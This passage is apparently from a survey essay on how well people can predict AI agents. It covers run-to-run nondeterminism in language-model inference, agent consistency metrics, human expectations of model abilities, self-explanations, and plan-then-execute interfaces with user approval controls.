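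Even with better training, agents generally score lower with people than with other agents. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found this when it tested another method with 40 people, and attributes the lower scores to differences in how much Overcooked the participants had played.

### Language models as partners

A program can describe a partner's actions to a language model in words, so the model doesn't have to learn the partner's habits from millions of practice games. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a cooking partner on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. One version used the person's past actions and messages to infer what the person was trying to do and adjusted its own actions to fit, while the other left this step out. The researchers also varied whether the person and the agent could send each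 other messages.

Sixty-eight people played both versions. When the agent inferred the person's intentions, the team did not perform significantly better, but people felt that they and the agent understood each other better. Teams did worst when both partners could send messages. Most participants found messages a burden, and they relied more on what the agent did than on what it wrote. The task was played in real time, so a message took seconds that a player could have spent cooking. Current language models are much stronger than GPT-4o mini, so the finding about team performance may be out of date, but the burden of reading and typing messages depends less on the model.

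### Whether a better forecaster is easier to forecast

A machine that models its partner adapts its behavior to an estimate of her that she can't see. Suppose the agent with the onion chooses the nearer pot 90 percent of the time if it estimates that its partner is an expert and 10 percent if it estimates that she is a beginner. If she thinks the two estimates are equally likely, her average surprise at its choice is 1 bit. If she knew the estimate, her average surprise would fall to 0.47 bits. An agent that had no model of its partner and always chose the same pot would soon cause no surprise.

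But a machine that models people may also behave more as they expect. The Fictitious Co-Play agent divided its work between two pots about as evenly as people did, while the agents it was compared with strongly favored one. A player who assumes that her partner will act as she would is therefore right more often with this agent. In line with this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that people understood an agent better when it inferred their intentions.

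Comments from Strouse and colleagues' participants support both views. One complained that some partners were so "chaotic" that it was impossible to adapt to them. Another found it most efficient when a partner picked a role and kept it, so that the player could take the other. An agent can satisfy both people if it adapts early in the game and then stays consistent. The training methods described here do not directly reward this, because the practice partners in the population methods are frozen and do not predict what the agent will do. Carroll and colleagues' agent had the same limitation, since it trained with a program that copied people but could not adapt.

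The evidence therefore slightly favors the view that modeling people makes a machine easier to predict, but most of it is what people said about their partners. Feeling that you understand a machine is weak evidence that you can predict it. HERB's viewers, for example, were confident when they misjudged its reach. Zhang, Liang and colleagues asked players whether each agent was consistent, but they discuss only how adaptive, frustrating and obstructive the agents were. A more direct test would pause the game at random moments and ask players what the agent will do next, comparing an agent that models them with one that doesn't.

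## How much language-model agents vary from run to run

A partner is harder to predict if it does not always do the same thing in the same situation. Language-model agents, such as the cooking partner built on GPT-4o mini, often behave differently when given the same task twice under the same settings. This run-to-run variability adds to the entropy part of an observer's surprise.

### Where the variation comes from

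A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose the model gives "north" a probability of 80 percent and "south" 20 percent at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "north" rises to about 94 percent. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token.

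The same request should always produce the same text at temperature 0, but it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why.

1. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1.
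2. A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
3. The batch size affects how the chips split up the additions, and so the order in which they add the numbers.
4. The model's scores for the possible next tokens change very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their order.
5. The model then continues from a different text.

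Thinking Machines Lab found that a server gives exactly the same answers when it receives exactly the same set of requests. An individual user still sees variation because she doesn't control who else is using the server. The finding rules out an explanation many engineers had given, that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order.

To measure the effect, the researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times, so two texts picked at random would match less than 8 percent of the time. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

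When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change slowed the model down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips can also change a model's responses.

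An agent's tools are a further source of variation. A web search may return different pages an hour later, and a flight that was available in one run may be full in the next. Rewriting the server's calculations does not remove this variation.

Small differences can grow over a long task because the model chooses each token based on the text before it, including its own earlier output. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyzes 60,000 runs by agents that fix bugs in real software. Runs of the same task often began to differ within the first few percent of their tokens, and the differences grew into different strategies for solving the problem. If an agent has a 98 percent chance of repeating each step of a previous run, it will repeat an entire five-step task about 90 percent of the time, but an entire 50-step task only about 36 percent of the time. Runs that take different steps may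 still reach the same result.

### Success and sameness

Reliability and consistency therefore need separate measures, as with the ticket machine that always failed in the same way. Reliability itself also takes more than one number to measure.

Two agents that process expense claims can both score 90 percent on average in different ways. An erratic agent succeeds on 90 percent of its runs of each task, while a patchy agent always succeeds on 90 percent of the tasks and always fails the rest.

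| Measure | Erratic agent | Patchy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success in one run | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that all eight runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks | 43% | 90% |
| Chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds, averaged over tasks | over 99.9% | 90% |
| Chance that two runs of a task have the same result | 82% | 100% |

The 43 percent is 0.9 to the eighth power. Someone who knows that an agent is patchy needs only one run of each task to learn which ones it can do. But they can't tell from one run of each task whether an agent is patchy or erratic, since both kinds fail about one task in ten. A second run would help, because about 18 of every 100 tasks would have a different result if the agent were erratic, and none would if it were patchy.

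Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs of the same task. Yao and colleagues used it in 2024 in τ-bench, a test in which an agent answers simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change their bookings and orders. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It is useful to a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but an airline that wants every customer with the same request to get the right answer needs pass^k.

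Neither measure detects differences in how an agent does a task. Suppose an agent can file a claim correctly by three routes, which it takes 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. It always succeeds, so it is fully reliable, but two of its runs take the same route only 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 46 percent of the time. An observer who knows these odds and always guesses the most common route will be right 60 percent of the time, so the rate at which runs match does not by itself measure how well people can predict the agent.

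*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores different kinds of variation separately. It uses "reliability" for a broader set of properties, including whether an agent can handle rephrased instructions and predict when it is likely to fail. The variation scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean less variation.

- Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It is 0.64 for the erratic agent and 1 for the patchy one. It would also be 1 for an agent that always fails.
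- Trajectory consistency has two parts. One compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, and the other compares the order of the actions.
- Resource consistency falls as the time, cost or number of calls to tools varies more between runs.

If one run searches, opens a file, edits it and tests the result, and another searches, edits, opens and tests, the two runs have the same mix of actions. But their order scores only 0.5, because two of the four steps must be replaced to turn one list into the other.

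The formula for outcome consistency somewhat overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds on half of its runs of every task should score 0, but with the five runs that Rabanser and colleagues used, it would score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure.

### What 15 models did

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web, running code and reading files. They set the temperature to 0 wherever a model allowed it, so most of the variation in those models must have come from something other than random token choice. Agents in ordinary use often run at higher temperatures and may vary more.

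Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents often failed in one run at a task that they had solved in another. They were considerably more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order of those actions, which Rabanser and colleagues summarize as "what but not when".

Agents were generally more consistent on τ-bench, where they choose from a fixed set of tools in a closed simulation, than on GAIA. Their use of computing resources varied especially widely on GAIA, as expected when agents must deal with changing web pages and external tools. For most models, resource use also varied more on harder questions. Outcome consistency rose with difficulty for some models and fell for others, partly because a weak agent that fails a hard question every time counts as perfectly consistent.

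### Ten runs of the same errand

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) used simpler tasks to show more exactly which parts of a run change. Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B) each did 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, for 1,140 runs in all. One task was to find Alice's email address and tell her that a meeting had moved. The ten simulated tools, such as a calendar and an address book, always gave the same answer to the same request, so all the variation came from the models.

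Yagubyan compared runs in pairs. The similarity between their sequences of tools averaged 0.87, where 1 means identical. For the details the agent gave the tools, such as a search term or the text of a message, it averaged 0.69. These details can differ harmlessly. If two runs email Alice the same message under different subject lines, they share two of four distinct details (the recipient and the message, but neither subject line), so their similarity is 0.5 even though Alice learns the same thing.

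The final replies to the user matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time, even when the agent used the same tools in the same order. A test that checks for an exact reply will therefore fail runs in which the agent did the job correctly.

Four of the 19 tasks were deliberately vague, such as "What should I focus on this week?" The similarity of the details was 0.52 on these tasks and 0.72 on the others. The similarity of the sequences was 0.79 on the vague tasks and 0.89 on the others. Some of this variation is reasonable, because a vague request has several good answers.

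Yagubyan concludes that clear instructions matter more for consistency than the choice of model, but reports the two effects on different scales. On a common scale, vagueness accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in the details, about as much as the choice of model. The evidence for the effect of vagueness is firmer, because the differences between models in the details were not statistically significant. Models did differ significantly in their sequences, where Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.71 and the others averaged between 0.87 and 0.92.

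When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60 percent of the time. Yagubyan suggests monitoring an agent's first two actions to catch most deviations. However, the easy tasks averaged only 1.9 tool calls and the hard ones 3.0, so runs had few later steps at which to diverge. The share of early divergences would probably be lower for a 50-step task, although the bug-fixing runs also diverged early.

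Overall, 77 percent of the runs were correct. When a model's ten runs of a task had very similar sequences, 90 percent were correct, compared with 61 percent when the sequences were less similar. Variation in the details was not significantly related to success. The link between similar sequences and success may partly result from the scoring, because a run counted as correct only if the agent had used all the necessary tools. An agent that sometimes skips one will have less similar sequences and fewer correct runs.

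An agent can also be consistently wrong, so agreement between runs is only a rough sign of success. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tests three models to compare how well success is predicted by agreement between runs and by the confidence each model states in its own answer. Agreement ranked a successful case above a failed one 65 to 74 percent of the time, and stated confidence did so 48 to 55 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. Low agreement is therefore the better warning of failure, but it misses many failures, and the extra runs cost money.

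### Stable averages and unstable cases

An agent's average score can stay almost the same while many of its individual results change, because tasks that switch from success to failure cancel out those that switch the other way. If the erratic agent does 1,000 tasks twice, about 180 will have different results, but its score will typically be within about 1 percentage point of 90 percent both times.

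*AgentLens* (2026) found that a coding agent's overall score can stay nearly the same from run to run while its results on individual cases change. The researchers ran the same setup with GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, five times. The overall score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Of the 32 cases they checked in detail, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 had mixed results. The true number of unstable cases may be higher, since a case that passes 90 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of passing all five runs.

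*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, incidentally measures variation between runs. It compares an agent that works alone with one that gets feedback from a simulated user. The feedback comes only after a first attempt has failed, so the two setups are identical until then. Even at temperature 0, first-attempt results differed between the two setups on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 percent). With a second model, they differed on 104 of 820 (12.7 percent). In one group of tasks, the success rate was 30 percent in one run and 0 in the other.

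Scores on a single long task can differ even more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on office work in real business software. On one expense-reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, and a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Doubao scored 0.10 every time, so its score was the easiest of the three to predict, but it was too low for the model to be useful for the task. Scores varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications. *SaaS-Bench* attributes this to the larger number of decisions, each of which can make an early difference grow.

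Averages are not always stable either, especially when a test has few tasks. *AgentSWE* (2026) re-evaluated the same agent four or five times on each of five tests. The standard deviation of the score ranged from 4.5 to 20.8, in each test's own units. In the 60,000 bug-fixing runs on a set of 500 tasks, the same setup's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

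A 2-point gain reported from a single run may therefore be due to chance. According to a summary of this work in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed because the effect of chance on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

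### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that makes the same mistake every time calls for a different remedy from one that makes a mistake now and then. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two kinds of error with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the agent's average behavior is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behavior differs between runs. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

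For coding tasks, they count how many tests an agent's program passes. If the agent passes a given test in a share *p* of its runs, its average squared error on that test is 1 − *p*. This is the sum of bias², which is (1 − *p*)², and variance, which is *p*(1 − *p*). The erratic agent, with *p* = 0.9 for every test, has an error of 0.10, of which 0.01 is bias² and 0.09 is variance, so its incoherence is 90 percent. The patchy agent has the same error, but all of it is bias², so its incoherence is 0.

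Incoherence can rise while an agent's results vary less from run to run, so it does not measure how much the agent varies. In this formula, an agent with the same chance of passing every test has an incoherence equal to that chance. If the chance rises from 50 to 99 percent, so does the incoherence, but the chance that two runs give different results on a test falls from 50 to about 2 percent. The incoherence is high because the agent's few remaining mistakes are random.

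Hägele and colleagues sampled each task at least 30 times in most of their experiments. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, bug fixing, and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks usually take longer, which might explain the pattern, so they also compared runs of the same task. On science questions and bug fixing, the longer half of the runs was more incoherent than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate.

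For the science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers also changed the examples they showed the model before each question, so some of the variance on those questions comes from different inputs and isn't strictly run-to-run variability.

Averaging several answers reduces variance. With o4-mini on science questions, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, as theory predicts, and the bias did not change. Agents can seldom average over runs, because some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Even when several runs can be compared, the gain may be small. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* found that choosing the majority answer improved agents' results by at most 2 percentage points.

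### Whether newer models vary less

Better models should vary less in their results. If an agent improves from 90 to 99 percent success on every task, the chance that eight runs in a row succeed rises from 43 to 92 percent. But agents are still far from that level on many realistic tasks. A model can also improve by learning to solve new tasks only some of the time, which makes its results more variable.

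Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency had improved little over two years of releases, although accuracy had risen steadily. Even the latest models they tested did not reliably improve outcome consistency on both tests. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. Yagubyan's results fit this pattern, since GPT-4.1 mini had the most similar sequences of the six models, though it was only slightly ahead of GPT-4.1.

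Hägele and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors overall. As the models grew, the share of errors that came from variance fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The models date from 2025, so the result is better evidence about the effect of size than about the newest agents.

*EvoWeb* (2026) tested later models on building and updating 32 web applications. Over three runs, the standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 may therefore be steadier, but three runs are too few to be sure. If its grades follow a bell curve, their true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.003 to 0.03. The grade is also an average over all the applications, so it could stay steady even if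 Fable 5 built each application differently from run to run.

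## Whether users can anticipate a language-model agent

A steady average grade over 32 web applications is a poor guide to what someone who ordered one of them will get. Measurements of run-to-run variation support the claim that an agent may take different steps each time it does a task, so nobody can say in advance which steps it will take. But this prevents a user from forecasting the agent's behavior and planning her own work around it only if the steps are what she needs to forecast.

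### What a user needs to know in advance

An agent files expense claims by one of three routes, which it takes 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, and it always succeeds. A user who knows this has an average surprise of 1.30 bits about the route and none about the result. If she only wants to be reimbursed, the variation does not matter to her. If the rarest route also emails her manager, her average surprise about the email is lower, at 0.47 bits, but she may care about it a great deal.

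A user also needs to know which tasks the agent cannot do. To a new user, the erratic agent and the patchy agent look alike, since each leaves her with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the next task will succeed. But the patchy agent always fails the same tasks, so her uncertainty about it comes entirely from not knowing which ones they are. She can learn this by trying each task or by generalizing from the ones she has seen.

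Making agents deterministic would therefore remove only part of the surprise. How much remained would depend on how well people generalize.

### Generalizing from a few answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people's expectations of a language model change when they see one of its answers. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate or kept it. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 sets of test problems.

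For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, but the changes they did make followed a pattern. A small language model trained on the judgments ranked a pair that changed people's estimates above one that didn't 81 percent of the time. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46 percent of the time) than after a right one (32 percent).

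People form expectations about a model in consistent ways, but its abilities may not match them. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly tracked the positions of soccer players who kept swapping places but failed on a nearly identical problem. People who saw the correct answer to the first problem became more confident that the model would solve the second.

Vafa and colleagues give a simple example of how a more capable model can be worse to use when people misjudge what it can do. A narrow model correctly answers only arithmetic questions. A broad model also answers multivariable calculus questions correctly, but fails on easier single-variable ones. A user who has seen the broad model solve a hard problem may conclude that it can do all mathematics. Given ten questions of each kind, she asks the narrow model only the arithmetic questions and gets 10 right answers out of 10. She asks the broad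 model all 30 questions and gets 20 right. If she gains 1 point for each right answer and loses 2 for each wrong one, she scores 10 points with the narrow model and 0 with the broad one.

The researchers then tested eight real models. For a user who will hand over a question if she is at least 50 percent sure the model will answer it correctly, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user who has to be 99 percent sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored highest, at 0.392. That gap is small and was measured on only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The expectations were also predicted by the trained model of people's beliefs rather than collected from people judging these eight models. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence than the survey.

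All these models are old, and newer ones fail on different questions. But the mechanism does not depend on their age or on variation between runs, since the analysis treats each model as giving one fixed answer to each question.

### Whether explanations improve forecasts

A user might understand a model better if it explained its answers. Researchers test this by measuring simulatability, which is how accurately a person can predict what a model will do on a given input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced a version for explanations in ordinary language. A person reads a question and the model's answer and explanation, then infers how the model would answer other questions, or says she can't tell. A good explanation lets her infer the model's answers to many new questions (generality) and infer them correctly (precision).

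Suppose a model advises against giving a dog chocolate because chocolate contains theobromine, which is poisonous to dogs. The explanation is general because it lets a user infer the model's answer about cocoa powder, which also contains theobromine. If the model approves of cocoa powder, the explanation was not precise, even though what it says about dogs is true.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested with 28 volunteers whether GPT-4's explanations help people predict its answers. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, where guessing would give 50. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

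The gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which may be chance. Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations help people anticipate the model is hard to accept, because people became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the same questions again. Viewers of the animated robot that showed forethought also became more confident without becoming much more accurate.

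According to the volunteers' notes, explanations helped when the model had stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up question, but helped little when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. When a follow-up reversed an assumption of the original question, people did worse than chance, at 36 percent without the explanation and 40 percent with it. Explanations could also mislead. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and wrongly predicted the model's answer about police officers.

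Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. With explanations, a weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. But the models' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60 percent of the time, so they are a poor substitute for people in such studies.

A user could ask the model how likely it is to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) did this for 1,140 programming tasks before the models attempted them. Every model tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they could not. Such forecasts can help a user decide which tasks to check first, but a user who took them at face value would check too few.

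### Plausible plans

Many agents can show a written plan before they act, so users don't have to infer the rest of the plan from its first steps, as a robot's partner does. Users still have to judge whether the plan will work and whether the agent will carry it out.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied this question in *Plan-Then-Execute* with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. For each of six simulated everyday tasks, the agent wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into a single action. The researchers chose three tasks for which the plan was correct and three for which it was flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both, and some could do neither.

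The table shows the results for the 63 people who could do neither. The shares who trusted each plan follow from the published scores.

| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan (out of 5) | Trusted the plan to work | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
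| Book two flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted 86 percent of the flawed plans and 87 percent of the correct ones. He and colleagues suggest that the plans were convincing because they were well organized and covered most of what the task required. The comparison is imperfect because the flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had found riskier. But higher risk should have made people more careful, and they still trusted the flawed plans about as often as the correct ones.

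To anticipate what the agent would do, participants had to notice that the currency plan put both exchanges in one main step. The agent carried out only one of them, because each main step produces a single action. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, but the plan looked complete to anyone who did not apply it, just as the 737's descent looked ready to start to a pilot who had forgotten the altitude panel.

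Editing plans raised the currency plan's average rating only from 2.0 to about 2.4, and the agent's success rate only to between 10 and 13 percent. It also lowered the average ratings of plans that were already good from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. People who could edit plans found the work more demanding and frustrating. Neither form of involvement significantly changed questionnaire ratings of how understandable and predictable the agent was.

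Correcting the agent's actions worked better where the agent made a visible mistake. For the Japan trip, it usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. The success rate rose from 6 to 23 percent when people could step in during the work, though most of them still missed the mistake.

### Whether agents follow their plans

The Japan trip also shows that a correct plan can be a poor forecast of what the agent will do. Across all groups, participants ended up with a top-rated plan 717 times, and in 235 of these cases, about a third, the agent still got the task wrong. In nearly half of these failures it chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount, and in nearly all the others it produced no valid action. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it would also write more convincing plans, so the effect on trust may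 not improve.

Programmers often give an agent a plan instead of letting it write one. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analyzed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models and eight variations of such plans. Without a plan, the agent followed ways of working learned in training, which were often incomplete or inconsistently applied. A poor plan hurt performance more than having none, and adding sensible stages early on could also make results worse when they did not fit the model's usual approach. An agent's habits therefore matter even when the user wrote the plan, and she can't learn those habits by reading it.

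*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) scores agents on how many of their announced steps they complete. The top score, 3, means that the agent followed its plan almost completely. Extra actions and repeated attempts do not lower the score unless they replace an announced step. The score suits a user who wants to know which stages the agent will go through and does not mind how it completes each one.

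The scale is less suited to a user who reads the plan and then leaves, because if the agent openly revises its plan, the score depends on the revised version. An agent that replaced its announced plan after two steps and followed the replacement would score well, even though the plan its user had read no longer predicted what it did.

### Planning and working together

Microsoft's Magentic-UI (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) lets people change an agent's plan as the work proceeds. It shows the plan as a list of steps in plain language, which the user can edit, and the agent starts only when she accepts it. If the agent needs a new plan later, it has to ask her again, so she knows about the change before the agent acts on it, but the request interrupts her.

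The plan also lets her supply what she knows. If she asks for a charger for a Microsoft laptop, an agent might reasonably plan to search Amazon. If she knows that only Microsoft sells the official charger, she can change that step before the agent buys the wrong one.

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. Participants often edited plans to add their own preferences. Several said the agent followed plans faithfully, but others complained that it ignored their changes. Some trusted results without good reason. One noticed that the agent was looking up an aquarium's prices on an unofficial site but accepted the answer anyway.

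The paper also reports that the share of tasks the agent solved on a test of general assistants rose from 30.3 to 51.9 percent when it had help from another language model simulating a user. That model had information about how to solve each task. The result shows that the agent could use good advice, but not that people would give such advice or could tell when the agent needed it.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for researchers that mixes planning and execution more freely. The agent proposes a plan inside a document, and the user can assign each step to herself or to the agent. She can run one step, correct its output and change the remaining steps before continuing.

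Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat version of the agent. They edited 28 of the 86 steps completed in Cocoa. They gave Cocoa a median rating of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer the agent, compared with 3 for the chat version (p = .005), but found the two about equally easy to use and equally useful. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week in their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves than in the laboratory, often steps that called for judgment.

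These ratings concern directability, and nobody measured whether Cocoa's users could forecast the agent better. The system does change how far ahead they have to forecast. Suppose each step of a five-step plan has an independent 90 percent chance of going as the user expects. The whole plan then has only a 59 percent chance of doing so, but if she checks after every step, she only ever has to forecast one step, with a 90 percent chance of being right. Several participants worked this way because an early mistake would have spoiled the later steps. Others let the whole plan run, since they could correct it afterward and saved time when nothing went wrong. As with Ana at the station, the value of waiting depends on how much harm a wrong forecast would do.

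### Limits, fixed versions and clear instructions

Limiting what an agent can do lets its user predict some of its behavior with certainty, even if she doesn't understand how it works. If the expense agent has no access to email, its user knows that it will not email her manager, and her surprise about that side effect falls from 0.47 bits to zero. However, the agent may now fail on the runs in which it would have used email, which makes her uncertain about the result instead. She would probably still prefer an unfiled claim to an unwanted email to her manager.

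Magentic-UI limits what its agent can do without the user's approval. Users can list the websites the agent may visit, and it has to ask before going anywhere else. The developers also sort actions by whether they can be undone. Scrolling a page never needs approval, and uploading a file always does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask the user.

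A user does not have to predict an agent's risky actions if the agent asks for her approval before taking them. But she has to be available to answer, and many participants wanted to leave the agent working in the background. They welcomed requests for approval before payments, though six of the 12 thought the agent did not need approval to add an item to a shopping cart. A user who gets many unnecessary requests may also stop reading them.

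A limit that software enforces gives the user more certainty than an instruction the model is supposed to obey, but it covers only what it specifies. For example, a user cannot tell from a list of permitted websites what the agent will buy from a shop on that list.

Keeping the same version of a model protects what a user has learned about it. Developers often identify versions by date, and Mozannar and colleagues ran their tests on two OpenAI models, in versions dated August 2024 and April 2025. The evidence that keeping a version fixed helps people is indirect and comes mainly from the 2019 game, in which a more accurate update cost players money because it made mistakes in different cases than the old version had. A fixed version can still behave differently from run to run, and web pages still change. The user also gives up improvements, so she may do better to switch when she chooses,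 after trying the new version on tasks she knows well.

Clearer task descriptions help in a different way, by reducing the number of reasonable things an agent could do. Yagubyan found that agents' actions varied more on vague tasks. An agent that always interprets a vague request the same way may still misunderstand what its user meant. When a participant in the Magentic-UI study asked about the price of visiting the Seattle aquarium, the agent looked up prices for people from outside Washington state, because the request didn't specify where the family lived.

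People often don't notice what they have left out of a request until they see the agent's interpretation. Magentic-UI therefore asks a question before it plans if the request seems unclear. Five of the 12 study participants wanted it to ask more often. One, who was looking for a restaurant, wished it had asked about her budget and whether she was vegan.
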